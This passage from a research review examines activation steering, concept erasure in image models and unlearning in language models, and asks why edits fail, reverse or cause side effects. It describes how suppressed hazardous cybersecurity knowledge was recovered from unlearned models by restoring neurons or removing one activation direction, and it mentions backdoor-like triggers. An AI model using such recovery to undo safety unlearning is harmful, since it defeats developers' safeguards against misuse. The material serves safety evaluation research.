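| SHS | 8% to 89% | 40% to 100% | 0% to 13% |
| SDD | 56% to 97% | 0% to 36% | 0% to 10% |
| SalUn | 36% to 94% | 83% to 91% | 0% to 10% |
| MACE | 4% to 39% | 5% to 3% | 10% to 27% |
| UCE | 0% to 0% | 2% to 3% | 0% to 0% |

The new images were of the same general kind as the erased concept, although the paper describes them as seemingly unrelated. Training on landscapes instead might restore fewer celebrities. But the new images did not include the erased celebrities, so the model can't have learned those faces from these images, and information about the faces must have survived the edit.

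*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also concludes that many edits leave a concept's representation largely intact. Its evidence is that the concept comes back after the model is trained on pictures of it. This evidence is weaker, because a model that had lost the concept could also learn it from those pictures. Comparing the edited model with one never trained on the concept would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

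UCE hardly changed after further training. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect this is because its formula redirects a celebrity's name straight to a broader idea, such as "a person", and alters only the cross-attention layers. But UCE was no better than most methods at handling new wordings in SEE, where 94 percent of the subclass prompts still produced a vehicle. Even before the new training, it also left unsafe content in 65 percent of pictures from prompts chosen to produce it. A durable edit can therefore still be narrow, so a developer has to test both how well it lasts and how many prompts it covers.

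Why would pictures of other people bring back an erased face? Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that training pushes the weights partly along the directions that the edit had cleared. They analyse a simplified model in which the predicted noise is just a matrix times the noisy picture, and derive

size of the training push along the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − α) × √γ

Here α is how much of the original picture remains at that step, and γ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those used in the new training. The paper concludes that any overlap makes some return of the erased concept inevitable.

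The bound does not guarantee a positive push whenever the training directions overlap with the erased concept, because γ is defined by the direction with the least overlap. Suppose the training uses the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the erased concept lies along (1, 0, 0). The first direction overlaps with the concept completely, but γ is zero because the second is at right angles to it. The bound then guarantees only that the push is at least zero.

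In the same simplified model, the push calculated directly is 2√(1 − α) × √k for a concept with k directions, whatever the new pictures show, because training requires predicting noise in every direction, including the erased ones. The simplified model therefore predicts some return after any further training, so it can't explain why Iron Man came back less often than the celebrities or why UCE resisted.

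### Facts that language models appear to forget

Developers also try to remove facts or dangerous knowledge from language models, a process called unlearning. Its success can depend on wording too. In an example from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn an author's genre using questions in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi's own script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

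*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found that whether a model seemed to have forgotten something could depend on the language used to test it, and recommends that benchmarks list the access paths they tested. Its main analysis applied one unlearning method to made-up facts taught by fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from what it learned in its original training.

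In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual MLP neurons before and after unlearning. They used public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it works like a steering vector that the model applies to itself. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it.

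The detailed figures come from a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual test, the model answers 1,987 questions by picking A, B, C or D. Some unlearned models scored close to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

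A model with no knowledge of the subject would also rank some right answers first, by luck or because they sound more plausible, so the changes inside the models are stronger evidence. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

The account describes two ways of hiding knowledge. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts like the trigger of a backdoor and disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In the second, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers and then suppresses it near the output. Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) did this by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, but by a factor of hundreds in TAR.

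Two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing only that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. Subtracting one direction is unlikely to supply thousands of facts about computer security, so the models must have kept many of them. Their scores before the subtraction were low enough that the knowledge would seem to have been erased, even on the test without letters, so the other nine models may also contain knowledge that the tests missed.

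The 2024 forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reported that RMU, an unlearning method, mostly flooded the residual stream with "junk" when the topic was hazardous. Removing the junk brought back much of the knowledge but not all, so some may have been erased or become harder to recover.

Researchers can also recover unlearned facts deliberately. A Microsoft and UMass team did so in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

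### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| The edit blocks only a name or wording. | The concept appears under another wording, while the original prompt stays blocked. | "Vehicle" and "car" after UCE |
| The concept has several routes. | Closing one route leaves another that works by itself. | "Starry night" after the erasure of Van Gogh's style |
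| The knowledge remains but the model doesn't use it. | The original prompt works again after a change that adds no information about the concept. | Celebrities after ESD, cybersecurity after K-FADE |

The evidence is strongest for unused knowledge, because the prompt stays the same and no new information is added. It is harder to tell whether an edit blocked one wording or closed a route through the network, because a new wording may itself open a different route. Saha and colleagues' experiment with repeated erasure has this problem. They erased 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", either one after another or all at once. Erasing them one after another removed the object more effectively, while models edited all at once still drew couches. This could mean that each edit closed another route, or only that it covered another wording.

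*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap, reports more direct evidence from inside language models that they recall facts through several paths. For 15 of 18 test facts, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. After the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. The remaining neurons still pointed to a famous Latin American writer.

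### Making an edit last

If a concept can be reached by several routes, a more complete edit has to cover more of the network. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that knowledge returns partly because most methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the first layer, and proposes editing that layer precisely as well. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) instead splits the vectors stored in the MLPs into interpretable features and removes the concept's features. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this lowered accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7 percent and improved robustness by up to 38 percent over leading methods.

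Image models need the same kind of test after further training. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for a concept staying suppressed after fine-tuning, and notes that existing work has paid it little attention. UCE's results suggest that the erasure of a celebrity's name can persist, but they don't show that a broad concept can be removed permanently.

Closing more routes is also likely to cause more damage, because concepts share routes. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the answer towards "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing this neuron to erase the model's knowledge of the tool could also weaken its answer about the Gospel.

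## How well the proposed preconditions explain the failures

The last column of this table gives the evidence that the broken assumption caused the failure.

| Case | Kind of failure | Broken assumption | How researchers measured it | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Opposite effect | Separability | Answer scores on each question | Correlation |
| Vectors for facts | No effect | Right site | Probability of the chosen answer, layer by layer | Experiment: the same recipe works at later layers |
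| SAE features | No effect | Detection implies control | Grades for written answers | Experiment: amplifying good detectors often does little |
| Vectors for tone or helpfulness | Side effect | Independence | Share of harmful requests answered | Mostly correlation: removing the overlap with refusal undid 11 to 25 percent of the change |
| Risk, backdoor, test-awareness and emotion vectors | Failure in a new setting | Transfer | Behaviour in games, conversations and coding sessions | Experiment for risk, only proposed for the others |
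| One vector with four behaviours | Side effect | Linearity | Behaviour at four strengths | Experiment, with a vector trained for the purpose |
| Recovery in mid-answer | No lasting effect | Passivity | Restarts that improve the answer | Experiment: disabling 26 features prevented about a quarter of recoveries |
| Erasing the horse | Side effect | Independence | Recognisable pictures of related concepts | Correlation |
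| Erased concepts that return | Return | Completeness | Pictures and answers after rewording or more training | Experiment |

Some of the links between preconditions and failures are nearly true by definition. If a vector changes other behaviours, it doesn't act independently, so "lack of independence" only renames the side effect. It becomes an explanation when researchers can measure it separately, for instance from the angle between two vectors, and use it to predict the side effect. Similarly, "the right layer" explains nothing if it only means the layer where steering worked. Researchers have proposed separate measurements for separability, independence and the right site, so these three can be tested as explanations.

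### Separability

Poor separation makes steering less reliable, but it only partly explains how well a trait can be steered. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability, which accounts for about 58 percent of the variation (0.76²). Some traits could therefore steer well despite poor separation, or steer poorly despite good separation.

Good separation is probably not sufficient either. The refusal vector worked only after it was cleaned, and steering Qwen2.5 3B at the best-separated layer backfired.

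That result is less surprising given that Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of only 0.56 after removing differences between datasets. A measure with a correlation that low can distinguish bad layers from decent ones and still miss the best layer.

The signal-to-noise ratio is easy to compute before steering, and more elaborate measures were no better at predicting steerability. One was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the activation differences occupy. It correlated with steerability at only 0.16 to 0.39 in the six models, and the correlation was negative for persona datasets but positive for truthfulness and safety datasets.

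Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering. The trait itself could be that factor, since the type of training prompt made little difference in Braun's tests.

### Independence

Steering regularly works even when the target behaviour isn't independent of other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on 67 behaviours of about 50 vectors that reliably changed their own target. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B at strengths that didn't degrade the text, and a judge model scored each behaviour from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 percent of the vector-behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about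 0.007 points, so general disturbance can't explain the side effects.

About 64 percent of the variation in side effects followed a single contrast between terse answers and elaborate ones, which had more initiative and explanation. A vector that appears to affect a dozen separate behaviours may therefore mostly make the model elaborate more.

Overlap between vectors predicted these side effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best variant reached 23 percent. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one a researcher adds, so it can't predict both results. The two effects had opposite signs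 in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where both were significant.

Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Li and colleagues had found a strong relation, but with only nine vectors. They also counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, often inside an attack template, whereas Ong and colleagues scored behaviour on several kinds of prompt, including borderline requests that were sometimes harmless. Overlap with the refusal direction may matter most when an attack has already brought the model close to complying.

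A better forecast follows the push through the network. From ordinary, unsteered text, Ong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later, and trained a linear probe r for each behaviour there. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Swapping i and j changes the result, because the formula uses one behaviour's steering vector and the other's probe. For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast was correct about the direction 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting size, because knowing which behaviours were easily disturbed by other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately.

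With SAE features, a lack of independence may even make steering easier. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours generally needed weaker steering to increase refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined the possible side effects by steering with 300 features in each of four models. One measure was how many other features changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

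Crowding was the strongest predictor of how cleanly a feature steered in GPT-2 small, but other properties mattered more in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, those features disturbed others less in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, the main benefit was that their effects were more consistent across contexts. Neither study measured both how easily steering increased refusal and how much it disturbed other features, so it is unclear whether the easiest features to steer with are also the most disruptive.

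Low measured overlap doesn't guarantee a clean edit in image models either, as the losses after erasing "castle" showed.

### The right site

Steering refusal works well at middle layers, where steering facts has almost no effect, so no single layer is right for every target. Some interventions also work at almost any layer. For example, ROME could replace facts at nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tried.

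Steering can have little effect even at a good site. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found a linear accessibility of 0.50 for grammatical gender. The steering vector pointed towards the right word, "she", but raised its probability by only 1.2 percentage points. Billa attributes the small effect to a lack of room for improvement, since the word already had a probability of about 0.4. But that probability could still have risen a long way, so something else probably limited the effect.

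Billa estimates that measuring linear accessibility before steering takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try every layer of a 32-layer model, and suggests not steering a concept whose accessibility stays below 0.05 at all layers. Measurements in a smaller model also helped predict steering in a larger one, as accessibility in Qwen2.5 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the steering effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

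Billa also tested whether steering at the right layer reduces side effects, by dividing the gain in the target's probability by the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. But the ratio is zero whenever steering doesn't change the target's probability, however little the unrelated predictions change, so it shows that layer 24 is more useful but not that steering there has fewer side effects.

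### Several sufficient causes of anti-steering

Any one of several causes can reverse a vector's effect on a given input. The vector may include a bias toward an answer letter, or a component to which later layers respond too strongly. The chosen layer may suit most inputs but not this one, or the steering may be so strong that it overshoots.

Some failures can be corrected by more than one remedy, which makes it hard to say how much of the problem each cause explains. Suppose a vector moves 30 of 100 inputs the wrong way, and removing the letter bias corrects 15 of them, cleaning the vector corrects 20, and choosing a layer for each input corrects 18. The corrections add up to 53, more than the 30 failures, because some inputs are counted more than once. Three separate studies could each correctly report fixing at least half of the failures. To distinguish the causes, researchers would have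 to apply the remedies separately and together to the same inputs.

Researchers have also mostly tested each predictor on only one kind of failure. The signal-to-noise ratio predicts the average shift between two answers, and linear accessibility predicts whether a word becomes more likely. Neighbour density predicts how hard a feature must be pushed, and κ predicts damage to related pictures. A vector could therefore score well on one predictor and still fail in a way that predictor doesn't cover.

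The 67 behaviours studied by Ong and colleagues would be a good test set for comparing predictors, because the study already measured both target effects and side effects. Computing the signal-to-noise ratio for each vector would show whether steering well-separated behaviours also causes smaller side effects.

### 23 methods compared with a prompt

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of benefits and damage. It covers 19 activation-steering methods, two kinds of prompting, two kinds of fine-tuning, and a control vector made from randomly grouped examples, all tested in Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 15 metrics. One metric measures how clearly the concept appears, and 11 measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, bias, truthfulness and refusal. The other three measure transfer to other languages and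 dependence on training data.

Yang and colleagues calculated a composite side effect by expressing each loss as a share of its metric's range and averaging the 11 results. By this measure, no activation method in either model made the concept clearer than the standard prompt did without also doing more damage, and stronger effects generally came with more damage.

An equal average is only one way to weigh the damage, so the comparison was repeated with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no method beat the prompt on both the concept and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, the figure was 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger one. This doesn't make the prompt the best choice for everyone, because some users might accept more damage in exchange for a stronger effect.

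The average can also hide a serious failure. A composite loss of 0.12 could mean that every metric fell by 12 percent of its range, or that one fell by its full range and the other ten by about 3 percent each.

The main weakness is the choice of layer. All the single-layer methods used layer 20, which is 77 percent of the way up the 2B model but 48 percent of the way up the 9B. Results from two versions of PSR suggest that this mattered. On English prompts in the 9B model, the version that steers at every layer raised the overall AxBench-style score by 1.18, and the single-layer version raised it by 0.93. In the 2B model, the gains were 0.95 and 0.32. Layer 20 may have been a worse site in the smaller model, so the poor results of other single-layer methods there don't necessarily reflect the methods themselves.

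Difference of means, the method behind CAA, did poorly in both the 2B and 9B models. With 24 labelled examples per concept, it raised the overall score by 0.03 and 0.21 respectively, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for the prompt. The random control scored −0.02 and 0.01.

The language tests show that a vector can transfer its intended effect and still fail, which measuring that effect alone would miss. In the 2B model, the difference-of-means vector made concepts about 0.31 points clearer both in English and, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But it reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, on a two-point scale. The vector kept only 46 percent of its overall benefit in those languages, while the prompt kept all of its own.

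### Steering during training instead

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes another loss of capability and a possible way to avoid it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Subtracting the matching persona vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but could also lower general-knowledge scores on MMLU.

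Their remedy was to add the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning. The training data pushes the model towards the trait, but if the vector already supplies that push, the weights don't need to change as much to fit the data. When the model runs without the vector, it then shows less of the trait. Anthropic reports that this limited the personality changes with little or no loss on MMLU.

The remedy works only if developers can intervene before the trait appears, so it can't replace steering for a model that already has the trait. A stable MMLU score also doesn't rule out changes in refusal or in the quality of longer answers.

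### How tests hide or create failures

*CorrSteer* (2025), a study of steering with SAE features, gives some support to Harabor and colleagues' warning that multiple-choice tests miss damage to longer answers. It measures side effects as the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. In Gemma 2 2B, this share was 19 to 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but 35 to 51 percent on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests. However, it was 41 to 50 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, so answer length is probably not the only reason for the difference.

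A vector can look fragile when it never reliably controlled the target behaviour. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one coefficient for each method and kept it fixed, as a developer would have to. Each method then had to pass three gates: control of the target behaviour, preservation of other abilities, and robustness to changed prompts. For refusal, they reported results for CAA and another method, ITI, in four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, which required a high score, a clear improvement and stable results. CAA preserved other abilities in all four models and ITI in none.

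Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate, and the reason is revealing. Ding and colleagues measured robustness as

retention = probability of the intended answer after the change ÷ probability before it

The most damaging change encoded the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in every reported case, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions. CAA failed in Llama 2 7B Chat, where its probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51 (a retention of 0.66), but passed in Gemma, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.48 (a retention of 0.83). Gemma had the lowest probability of the eight before the change, so its probability had the least room to fall before reaching the level of guessing.

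Testing the unsteered model on the same encoded questions would show how much of the drop came from steering. SteerScope makes this kind of comparison in its language tests, where it measures every gain against the unsteered model in the same language.

Reporting only the target behaviour hides damage to other behaviour. Bas and Novak's vectors scored well on personality traits, but across all the steering trials, answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. A developer who saw only the trait scores could choose a vector that gives the model the right personality but makes its answers less relevant and coherent.
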